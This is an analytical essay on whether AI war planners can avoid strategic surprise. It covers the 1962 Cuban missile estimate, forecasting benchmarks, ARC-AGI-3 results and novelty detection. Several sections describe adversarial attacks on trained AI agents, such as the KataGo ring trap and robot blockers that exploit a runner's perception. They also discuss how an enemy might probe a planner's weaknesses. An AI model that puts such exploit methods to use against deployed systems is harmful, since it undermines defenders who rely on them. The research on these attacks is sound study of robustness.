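Sherman Kent headed the board that produced the estimate. His *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) explains that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious throughout the Cold War and must have known how angry Americans were about Cuba. Kent writes that the pattern of Soviet foreign policy "shouted out its negative" on whether they would put missiles there. Observers in Cuba had supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in six months. With hindsight, the CIA's inspector general could link eight of them to the missiles. Kent thought that at most three should have raised the alarm, and none of those had arrived by 19 September.

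The CIA's director, John McCone, reached the opposite conclusion with no better evidence. By his own account in *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31*, he raised the possibility of medium-range missiles as early as 10 August. He focused on the purpose of the new anti-aircraft missiles rather than on what Moscow had done before, as the board did. They were expensive, and there seemed to be more of them than the Soviet Union gave most of its satellite states. On 10 September he cabled from his honeymoon in France that they might be meant to hide the arrival of offensive missiles from American aircraft. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the board replied that it still found other explanations more reasonable. On 20 September McCone responded to the finished estimate, arguing that a missile base would give Moscow such a strong bargaining position elsewhere that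 it might take an unexpected risk.

This is a good example of abduction, but it is only one correct guess, and parts of it were wrong. On 7 September he suspected portable short-range missiles. The board's explanation was also reasonable, because Castro had cause to fear an invasion after the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

The two sides may have disagreed less about the evidence than about what to do with it. If the chance of missiles based on precedent was 5%, and such heavy air defences were three times as likely if missiles were coming as if they were not, the odds would rise from 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14%. The board could still be right that missiles were unlikely, and McCone could be right that the risk justified more flights over the island.

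He didn't get them in time. After incidents elsewhere, Secretary of State Dean Rusk worried about losing a U-2, so officials replaced a long flight over Cuba with two along its edges and two short crossings. On 4 October McCone complained that nobody had photographed the western end of the island for over a month. Those restrictions would have hurt any analyst, human or machine, working from the photographs.

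The record of precedents was incomplete. In 1959 the Soviet Union had briefly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany, as the historians Matthias Uhl and Vladimir Ivkin described in 2001. That case might not have changed the estimate, because East Germany was much closer to the Soviet Union and the risk was smaller. But a move can look unprecedented because the precedent is missing from the records, and a model trained on those records would lack it too.

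Kent's main defence was that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had blundered. The board had correctly predicted how Americans would react to missiles in Cuba and had assumed that Khrushchev could predict it too. Kent thought no method could foresee when an enemy was about to make "a dramatically wrong decision". He also opposed warning readers about everything an opponent could do, because they would either stop listening or panic. Smith (2007) was less forgiving in *The Perils of Analysis*, concluding that knowing about mental traps isn't enough to avoid them.

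A planner that assumes a competent enemy can be surprised by a blunder, as Kent's board was, but the blunder often still fails. The United States responded with a naval blockade, and Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles two weeks after the photographs. He did get an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw missiles from Turkey.

### Handel's paradox and the price of a political surprise

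Michael Handel described a paradox that makes risky moves hard to predict. The riskier a move is, the less the defender expects it. The defender therefore prepares less for it, which makes the move less risky.

Some invented numbers show when this works. An ordinary attack fails 40% of the time against a prepared defender and 10% of the time against an unprepared one. A bold attack fails 90% and 20% of the time. If a is the probability that the defender has prepared for the attack in question, the chances of failure are

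ordinary attack: 0.1 + 0.3a

bold attack: 0.2 + 0.7a

If the defender is 80% likely to be ready for the ordinary attack and 10% likely to be ready for the bold one, the ordinary attack fails 34% of the time and the bold one 27%, so the bold attack is safer. The ordinary attack becomes safer if the defender is more than 20% likely to be ready for the bold one.

A planner that rates enemy options by how well they would do against a prepared defence will fall into this trap. A planner that solves the game for both sides at once can avoid it, but only if its model includes the bold attack, because its solution will then account for the fact that ignoring the attack invites it. The paradox also covers only the risk that the defender will stop the move. Khrushchev's main danger came after his missiles had arrived, when the Americans found them.

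Political surprises can do damage even when they work. *The Diplomacy of Surprise* (Handel, 1981) examines moves by Hitler, Nixon and Sadat, and its cases show how much of the damage is to relations with friends. Nixon's government told Japan about his planned visit to China only minutes before he announced it in July 1971, although Tokyo had supported Washington's China policy for two decades. Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, flew to Jerusalem in November 1977 and eventually recovered the Sinai peninsula from Israel. But two of his foreign ministers resigned over his dealings with Israel, and the Arab League suspended Egypt for ten years. Sadat had made the decision with almost no staff work, which protected the secret but meant that nobody could warn him about the consequences.

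Many political surprises also need a partner. To get the pact, Hitler had to offer Stalin territory that Germany might have wanted for itself. In the convoy example, the neighbour has to accept the gas deal, and could reveal the offer or ask for more.

A government can't repeat a political reversal the way an army repeats a drone raid, so the number of uses in the earlier formula is usually one, which makes timing important. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, modelled when to use a means of surprise and when to save it for something bigger, since using it risks revealing it. His examples include sudden changes in standard operating procedures. By that logic, Soviet caution before 1962 was an asset because it made the missiles in Cuba harder to predict, and Khrushchev used up much of that asset by deploying them.

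### Brenner's argument that AI cannot end surprise

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues that AI will not free governments from strategic surprise. He made the case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, published in the winter 2025/26 issue of *International Security*, and in a shorter essay the following April, *Myth of the AI Oracle*. He expects AI to improve planning and short-term forecasts, but he rejects the belief that a powerful enough system could foresee everything.

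He begins with missing data. Secretive states such as North Korea are hard to spy on, classification rules keep related information separated, and opponents plant falsehoods. These problems are real, but human analysts face them too, and if anything, software that can read every report has an advantage.

Brenner next argues that AI depends on history, using Cuba as his example. He says the analysts went wrong because the Soviets had never done anything similar, and that a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same kind of error. Such a system probably would, but the analysts made this error without AI, and one person in their organisation avoided it. Cuba therefore shows that reasoning from precedent is dangerous, whoever does it. Brenner also overstates his case when he says AI "can be trained only on past events", since self-play agents learn from simulated games.

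Brenner then argues that the future is open. The same situation can lead to several outcomes, so even perfect knowledge of the present would leave room for error. He compares politics with the weather, where forecasts become less accurate further ahead. Politics is even harder to predict because governments react. If an army moves to block a predicted attack, the enemy may attack elsewhere. These limits rule out certainty for both people and machines, but a planner can still give useful probabilities or keep a reserve.

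Brenner also worries about closed minds. He mentions Israel's intelligence chief in 1973, who was sure that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, and American officers in 1941 who refused to wargame an attack on Pearl Harbor because they found it too improbable. He is right that software can't force a commander to listen. But a program can generate improbable scenarios that people might be embarrassed to propose, so AI might help a little with this problem.

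His most recent example is the war with Iran that began in February 2026. By Brenner's account, President Trump was certain the Iranian government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. Brenner offers this as a case of human certainty and doesn't suggest that an AI planner made the mistake. It would also be a poor example of novelty, because Iran had been threatening for decades to close the strait.

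Brenner thinks rival AI systems will usually disagree, but that surprise would become more likely if they ever produced a consensus within a government. In 1962 McCone disagreed with the board, and his doubts kept the question of missiles open. AI could make such dissent rarer. If every office in a headquarters consulted the same model, they might all get the same answer, and any dissent would have to come from someone willing to contradict it.

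Brenner therefore makes a good case that surprise will still happen despite AI. But nearly all the people caught by surprise in his examples are officials working without AI, so his case does little to support the strong claim.

### How well AI forecasts political events

Forecasting tests allow a more direct comparison. Most use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, with o = 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

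Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A perfect Brier score is zero, and a forecaster who answers 50% every time gets 0.25. ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of people and language models, takes its questions from forecasting tournaments and prediction markets. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that people in this comparison had seven days to answer, while the models received the questions 24 hours before the deadline.

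*Foresight Arena* (2026) lists previously published scores on ForecastBench, where lower is better. The best language model scored 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when it could also see a crowd's forecast. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096. A more recent system seems to have closed that gap. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report by the system's developers, describes its performance on ForecastBench as indistinguishable from superforecasters'. The best AI systems may therefore already forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions about world events.

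A good average score can hide failures on rare events. If war breaks out in 5 of 120 cases, a forecaster who says 4% every time gets a Brier score of about 0.04 without giving warning of any of the five wars. That looks far better than the superforecasters' score, though theirs came from different questions.

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, found something similar in practice. She asked two language models, in 660 cases from 22 countries, whether a country's deaths from armed conflict would rise above 130% of their recent level over the next 30 days. She scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards catching escalations while penalising false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.33, no better than answering "yes" every time, and Meta's Llama-3.3 scored 0.37. A simple regression on eleven features of recent violence, with no country names, scored 0.40.

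The most relevant cases came from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, which get a lot of news coverage relative to the amount of fighting they see. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of these 120 cases, so it missed the five escalations that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023. The regression caught all five but raised about 17 false alarms. Llama made the opposite error on seven countries that get little coverage, such as Myanmar and South Sudan, predicting escalation in all 210 cases. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into violent and peaceful ones instead of forecasting.

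The comparison somewhat favored the regression, which used recent figures on deaths, while the language models were given only the country's name and the dates. When Nemkova gave the models three months of event counts, GPT-4o caught three of the five escalations, but its overall score fell to 0.17. Event counts are still less informative than death figures for predicting deaths. Both models are also much weaker than those available in late 2026, and she did not compare them with human forecasters. The results are a reason to check how a model handles quiet countries, but five escalations are too few to establish how often it will miss one.

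Belarus and Poland come closest to a test of wars that begin after a long peace, since neither had much armed conflict in the data. A proper test would need many such wars, and few have occurred. Researchers can't easily use older events either, because a model asked to forecast the Nazi-Soviet pact, for example, has been trained on accounts of it. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites evidence that telling a model to forecast as if the outcome were unknown doesn't reliably work.

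Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using the 2026 war with Iran, which began after the models' training data ended. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave the models only the news available at each one, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. Some models predicted escalation before the shooting started. The models did better on economics and logistics than on politics with several actors and ambiguous signals. Their early forecasts tended towards rapid containment, then shifted towards a longer war as news came in. Although the war was new to them, the models could reason about much of it and revise their forecasts. Li and colleagues present this as a case study, not a forecasting benchmark, so it doesn't establish whether the models did better than experts.

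All these tests also give the forecaster a question that somebody has already written. Li and colleagues based theirs on what people in the region and news analysts were wondering about. A planner facing an unprecedented political move has to come up with the question without that help. If someone in Tokyo had asked in early August 1939 whether Germany might sign a pact with Moscow that month, even an answer of 10% could have prompted the government to prepare for it. A better test would have models list possible political moves in advance, and would then measure how many of the moves that later surprised governments were on the list and how long the list had to be.

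## What tests on trained AI systems show

An enemy who wants to exploit novelty would look for questions that make a particular model fail, but nobody chooses the questions in a forecasting test that way. Games are closer to that situation because researchers can let an attacker play a trained program repeatedly, look for positions the program handles badly, and count the attacker's wins.

The best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules define every possible move, so an opponent can't make one that a Go program doesn't model. If an opponent can still beat a very strong program by steering it into unfamiliar positions, adding missing moves to a war planner's list won't be enough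 to protect the planner.

### How an attacker learned to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search examines possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

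Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo so that only the adversary learned during the attack, whereas in self-play both sides keep improving. The adversary had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could submit any position and find out which moves the network favoured. It used those answers when looking ahead, so it planned for the moves KataGo was likely to play rather than those of a perfect player.

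An adversary that starts with random moves would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn very little, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions. Whenever it won often enough, they switched to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

The adversary first learned to trick the Go program KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training the adversary took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. A simple rule limiting when KataGo may pass stopped the trick, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

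Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the patched program. This time it took about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and the weakness it found was much harder to fix. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring so badly that it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects the estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

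| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

More search helped, but not nearly enough. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The search probably fails to correct the error because the same network judges the positions it reaches. A war planner that tests thousands of variations of a plan could have the same problem if one learned model scores them all.

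The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it easily, but it defeats a program that beats professionals. It wins only because it has learned that particular program's mistakes.

Some of that knowledge also worked against other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both also stronger than human players. People did far better with the same idea. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the trap without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trap against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

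The great effort needed to find a trick that beats an AI system protects a defender only until somebody finds it. After that, a person can learn the trick from game records and use it against systems the attacker never had access to.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals trained with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of its users had exploited the ring before their program found it, even though an amateur can understand the weakness once somebody points it out.

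### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring trap was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

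Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, searched more thoroughly for a defence. They started with the developers' own approach, which by then included more than twice as much training on ring positions. They also ran a nine-round arms race, repeatedly training an adversary to beat KataGo and then training KataGo to beat the adversary. Finally, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, because some people suspected that KataGo's usual network evaluated groups of stones too locally to handle a large ring.

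None of these defences survived newly trained attackers.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known ring positions | A larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Training on known ring positions | The "gift" trick | 512 visits | 91% |
| Nine-round arms race | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | A long ring, found by a fresh attacker | 512 visits | 81% |
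| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The gift trick exploited a new weakness, unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. It makes this mistake even though it trained under that rule and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

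The arms race taught KataGo to beat the adversaries it had seen, and its final version lost only a few per cent of games to them. But the new attacker in the table beat that version after using less than 5% as much computing as the defended program. To a human, all the rings look much alike and are about equally easy to deal with, whereas KataGo seems to have learned to handle them more or less one at a time.

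Tseng and colleagues suggest that the balance favours attackers, but their results are a little more mixed. The fresh attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender's search rose from 512 visits to 4,096, so the arms race had made KataGo considerably harder to beat. Finding new attacks during the arms race also took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. They didn't test some other promising training methods, such as those behind the best poker and Stratego programs.

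The weak claim depends mainly on how long each repair takes. Within about five months, KataGo went from losing almost every game against the original adversary to winning almost every game, with only a tiny share of its training games devoted to the problem. Once the first ring attack stopped working, an attacker would have needed a second, which it could have found. An attacker might therefore gain a series of temporary advantages but no permanent one.

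Weaknesses may also become easier to find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game situations in which trained agents fail. Unlike the Go attack, it doesn't require training an adversary, and it works on agents of any design. Defenders could use such a tool as easily as attackers, provided they run it before attackers do.

### Whether being unusual is enough

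The Go adversary's games look strange, but that doesn't show that strangeness beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) reported an earlier experiment that tested this explanation directly.

Researchers used pairs of simulated robots that had learned simple sports by playing against each other. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The researchers stopped the runner from learning further and trained a new blocker against it, with less than 3% as much practice as the runner had received. The new blocker won 86% of games without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

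When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games, so the blocker's wins must have depended on the runner seeing it. Against a normal opponent, the runner did worse when the opponent's position was hidden.

The researchers also recorded the activations in the runner's network (the numbers its units produce while processing an input) during games against a normal opponent. They fitted a statistical model to these numbers and used it to calculate how probable the activations were against other opponents. The activations caused by the trained adversary were the least probable. Odd behaviour by an opponent can evidently push a trained agent into internal states that its training rarely or never produced.

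But the same experiment included two other odd opponents, one that moved at random and one that lay limp. The random opponent caused activations nearly as improbable as those caused by the adversary, yet both opponents won less than 1% of the blocking and sumo games. They did better only in a penalty shootout, where they won 30% to 50% of games, presumably because a goalkeeper can do quite well when the kicker misses. Most of the agents coped with behaviour they had never seen when it wasn't designed to defeat them.

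Trained agents often handle situations outside their training data, which is a serious problem for the strong claim. The attacker has to find one of the rare unfamiliar situations that also cause a bad decision. In these experiments, that took millions of steps of practice against the exact agent under attack.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) turns the difference into two separate ways of attacking chess models. These models, which learn from records of games, assign a probability M to each possible next move. An attacker who wants novelty can choose the legal move a with

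the smallest M(a | moves so far)

which is the move that the model least expects. An attacker who wants errors can choose the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply:

the largest M(illegal reply | moves so far, a)

Both attackers need the model's probabilities. An enemy without access to the planner can only guess at the first quantity, based on what the planner's training data probably lacks, and has even less information about the second. The opponent with the gas deal is in roughly this position, knowing that few convoy logs contain a neighbour that changes sides but not how the planner will respond to one.

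OpenAI Five, a program that learned the team video game Dota 2 by self-play, beat the world champions in April 2019. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to see whether creative or unfamiliar play could consistently exploit it. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%, and lost 42 games to 29 teams. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which people abandoned the game, it still won 99%.

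Inventive play by more than 3,000 teams rarely beat OpenAI Five, but the players had only a few days and no copy to practise on. They were also restricted to the 17 characters it supported, out of 117 in the full game, which ruled out many of the novelties that could have hurt it most.

### Marines in a cardboard box

Two military cases often appear in discussions of this subject. Both concern perception, which is recognising what a camera sees. A detector that misses a soldier gives the planner bad information, but it doesn't choose a course of action.

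In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how engineers working for DARPA spent six days training a detector to recognise people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to approach the detector and touch it without setting it off, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a small fir tree.

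The robot experiment needed a long computer search to find a novelty that worked, but the Marines did not. They had spent six days as the detector's training material, so they knew it had been trained mostly on people walking upright. The system was also narrow, with a small training set. A broader detector might recognise a somersaulting man, and a sentry would certainly have noticed people giggling inside a box.

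The second case is the US military's Maven, whose software identifies objects in images. Manson (2024) reported in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* that soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60%. In snow, which is a covariate shift like the one in the winter convoys, Maven's rate could drop below 30%. These figures are more than two years old and the software has changed since, so they are weak evidence of how well Maven recognises tanks now.

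### Learning unfamiliar games from nothing

KataGo, OpenAI Five and the simulated robots each learned one game. Armed forces are now trying out planners that increasingly use general-purpose language models, which can reason about a new situation as it arises. The most direct test of that ability is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games that come without instructions.

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, select a cell or undo the last action. The player receives no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. It has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it, over a series of levels that get harder. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and anything that resembled an existing video game. They also treated two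 games as too similar if one short program could solve both.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished it on their first encounter. The scoring compares the number of actions that the AI needs with a human baseline:

score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore gets 1% for the level. A separate rule caps the credit for beating humans, and later levels count for more. An AI that scores 0.5% may still have solved some levels very inefficiently.

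The best scores rose quickly during 2026. The foundation measured them on puzzles it keeps private, and for the table it used a simple setup meant to treat all companies' models alike.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March launch, as rescored in April | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

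Astra scored much higher, 99.9%, in a second test on the same day. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its actions and controls what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories to fit in memory.

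OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and that the setup also dropped the oldest part of the history once it got too long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later supported the same conclusion.

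TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, which makes the popular comparison between them misleading. Astra's score comparable to Sol's is 62.7%. Memory mattered so much that Astra scored 96.7% on OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score on the standard harness.

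A headquarters would face the same choice of setup. If officers open a new session with the planner for each question, it may have to work out an unfamiliar situation from scratch each time. The same model could do far better if it keeps a record of what it has tried and why. A planner's performance in unfamiliar situations can therefore depend on a setting that neither the commander nor the enemy knows about.

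### Whether the machine adapts more slowly than people

The strong claim requires machines to cope worse with novelty than people do. ARC-AGI-3 no longer provides much evidence of this, at least for puzzles of this kind. It seemed to in early 2026, when people could solve every game and the best model scored 0.5%.

On OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize drew the baseline from about 500 members of the public, using the median player among those who finished each level. These players weren't experts, and a trained puzzle-solver might do better. The number of actions is a reasonable measure of how much experience a player needs before understanding a new situation, and by that measure Astra now needs less than a typical person.

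The 99.9% run cost much more than the human testers, though the difference would matter little to an army. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game plus a bonus for each game they finished.

How Astra solved the games also bears on Hunter and Bowen's argument that machine learning can't do abduction. Astra wrote compact notes for itself on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next. In another test, where it could also run its own code, one game was a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find a path, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Proposing a rule to explain a surprise and then testing it is very close to what Hunter and Bowen say machines can't do. Their argument was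 about the kind of reasoning involved rather than the size of the problem, so the result is relevant even though a maze is a far smaller world than a war.

The games may have been more familiar to Astra than they look, and some of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% might reflect practice with similar puzzles. The foundation believes that companies' models had effectively practised for its two earlier benchmarks, perhaps on huge numbers of similar puzzles generated by a model. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but doesn't rule it out.

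An early trial shows how narrow such preparation can be. Researchers built harnesses for three of the public games and then tested them on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Similarly, after KataGo's developers prepared it for one attack using a ring of stones, it lost to a different ring attack.

### Changing the rules of a familiar game

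A completely unfamiliar puzzle gives the player no old habits to overcome. Many induced novelties do require overcoming old habits because they look familiar, as the coast highway did after the enemy got night drones. Changing a rule in a game the system knows well is a better test of this problem.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested language models on familiar tasks with altered rules. One task was to judge whether a chess opening was legal if the knights and bishops swapped starting places. Another was to add numbers in base 9, where 27 + 62 makes 100. The models could do some of these altered tasks, but they were much less accurate than on the ordinary versions, which suggests that part of their skill was tied to the usual rules. The models are now several generations old, and the size of the drop may be very different today.

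In a more recent test, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) used a network trained only on chess. It nearly always chose legal moves, even in positions very unlike those in its training data. They also tested it on Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The network adapted its play to some extent but was weaker than conventional chess programs that search ahead. This fits the earlier distinction between learned planners and search planners, since the search programs don't need to have seen a starting position before, provided that an engineer has given them the right rules.

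Commercial games provide some looser evidence. OpenAI cites a user's demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card-based strategy game released after the model's training cutoff. The sequel shares a lot with the first game, so the model already had useful knowledge, as a planner would in most wars. Sol also completed the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. A few successful runs don't establish a success rate, and neither game has an opponent who adapts to the model.

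In the chess questions, the researchers told the models what had changed, which an enemy won't do. A model that plays well under a new rule when told about it might still follow the old rule for some time if it has to notice the change itself. Good public tests of this in wargames are hard to find, although there is separate research on agents designed to detect novelty. A useful test of an AI war planner would change one rule halfway through a campaign without announcing it and count the turns until the planner's orders reflected the change.

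### What differs in war

Few states would have the Go attacker's advantages. It could lose any number of practice games, and each one gave it a clear result to learn from. A government can't fight the same campaign thousands of times, so it would have to practise on a stolen copy of the enemy's planner, or on a similar system and hope that the weakness carried over. When the original Go adversary played Leela Zero without more training, it won 6.1% of games, which is remarkable for such a poor player but far too low to rely on in war. Pelrine's much better results suggest that an attacker should use a computer to find the idea and people to adapt it.

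In Go, an attacker can practise with just a copy of the AI and the rules. In war, even a perfect copy of the planner wouldn't be enough, because the attacker also needs a simulation that shows what would really happen after the planner makes its mistake. If the simulation leaves out the neighbour's government, for instance, the attacker will never find the gas deal, however many games it plays.

KataGo was also frozen during each attack, which made it an unusually easy target. A real headquarters can update its planner, switch to a different one or ignore its advice. But Gleave and colleagues note that operators of safety-critical systems commonly freeze a model after testing it, so that retraining doesn't introduce new faults. An army that takes months to approve each update would give an attacker that long to study the current version.

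In other ways Go is easier for the defender than war is. The attacker can only place a stone or pass, and both sides see the whole board. In war the opponent has far more possible actions, including ones nobody has thought of, and the planner has to infer most of the situation from incomplete reports. Tseng and colleagues conclude that if a hugely superhuman program can't be made robust in Go, more open-ended tasks will probably be harder still. The main reason to doubt this is that a general-purpose model, unlike KataGo, can reason about its situation in words and look up an unfamiliar tactic.

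ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, gives the AI several kinds of help that it wouldn't get in a war. Every game has a solution that ordinary people have found. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and nothing happens until the player acts, so the AI can think for as long as it needs. It gets a clear signal when it completes a level. A failed experiment usually uses up only a few actions, and there is an undo button. ARC Prize says that the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

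These games also lack an opponent who tries to stop the player from learning. An enemy with a new weapon can hide it between uses, vary how it works or feed the defender false explanations. Some losses also can't be reversed. After the neighbour closes the valley road, a planner as quick as Astra might need only one silent convoy to work out the new rule, but the sixty trucks would already be gone.

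## How a defender can detect novelty and adapt to it

A planner that has lost one convoy to a closed road can still save the next if it detects the change and corrects its model in time. Researchers call this correction "accommodation", a term that covers any change to a model or to behaviour that restores performance after a novelty. Most designs try to detect the novelty first, and the usual methods differ mainly in how early they detect it.

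### Three ways to detect novelty

A defender can get the earliest warning by comparing each new report with the training data. A program fits a probability model p(x) to past reports and raises an alarm when p(x) for a new report is below a threshold. If the past reports cover only summer, a report of a snowbound road should get a very low p(x), and the alarm can sound before a column sets out.

Such models sometimes rate unfamiliar data as more probable than familiar data. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes image models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, that gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers. This tends to happen when the new images are simpler than the training images.

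A more accurate probability model wouldn't necessarily help. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Anyone who saw it would still suspect a swapped coin, because a typical run has about 60 heads. Similarly, an unfamiliar input can lie closer to the peak of a distribution than ordinary inputs do. *Machine Learning* (2025) adds that even perfect density estimation can't guarantee good detection.

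Another method is to train several models on the same task and raise an alarm when their answers differ. But models trained on the same convoy logs may all agree about a situation that none of them has seen. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is a more basic problem, which is that a classifier's confidence only compares the labels it knows. A program that separates cats from dogs may therefore confidently call an aeroplane a cat, just as the convoy halt was logged as traffic.

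Looking inside the classifier doesn't reliably help either. In one test, researchers trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used its internal features to pick out pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The score was 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the network's training hadn't required it to distinguish cats from dogs. In tests on larger networks, keeping only the most useful features raised scores by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features that helped with one kind of unfamiliar image made other kinds harder to detect, so a defender would have to know in advance which kind to expect. These results come from image classifiers and may apply less well to a language model that can describe a halted convoy in its own words instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels.

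The remaining method waits to see what happens. The planner predicts how its plan will unfold, compares the prediction with events, and adds up the differences:

C = Σ γⁱ × ‖o(i) − e(i)‖, summing over the steps i of the plan

Here e(i) is the expected situation at step i, o(i) is the observed one, and the bars stand for the distance between them. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight because small prediction errors build up over time. An alarm sounds when C passes a threshold.

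On the valley road, for example, the planner might expect the trucks to be 30, 60, 90 and 120 km from the port after one, two, three and four hours. The neighbour stops them at 60 km. With γ = 0.9, C is zero for two hours, about 22 after three hours and about 61 after four. A threshold of 20 would trigger an alarm in the third hour, while a short traffic jam that put the column 10 km behind would add only about 7 at that point. The alarm comes too late to help these trucks but early enough to hold back the next column.

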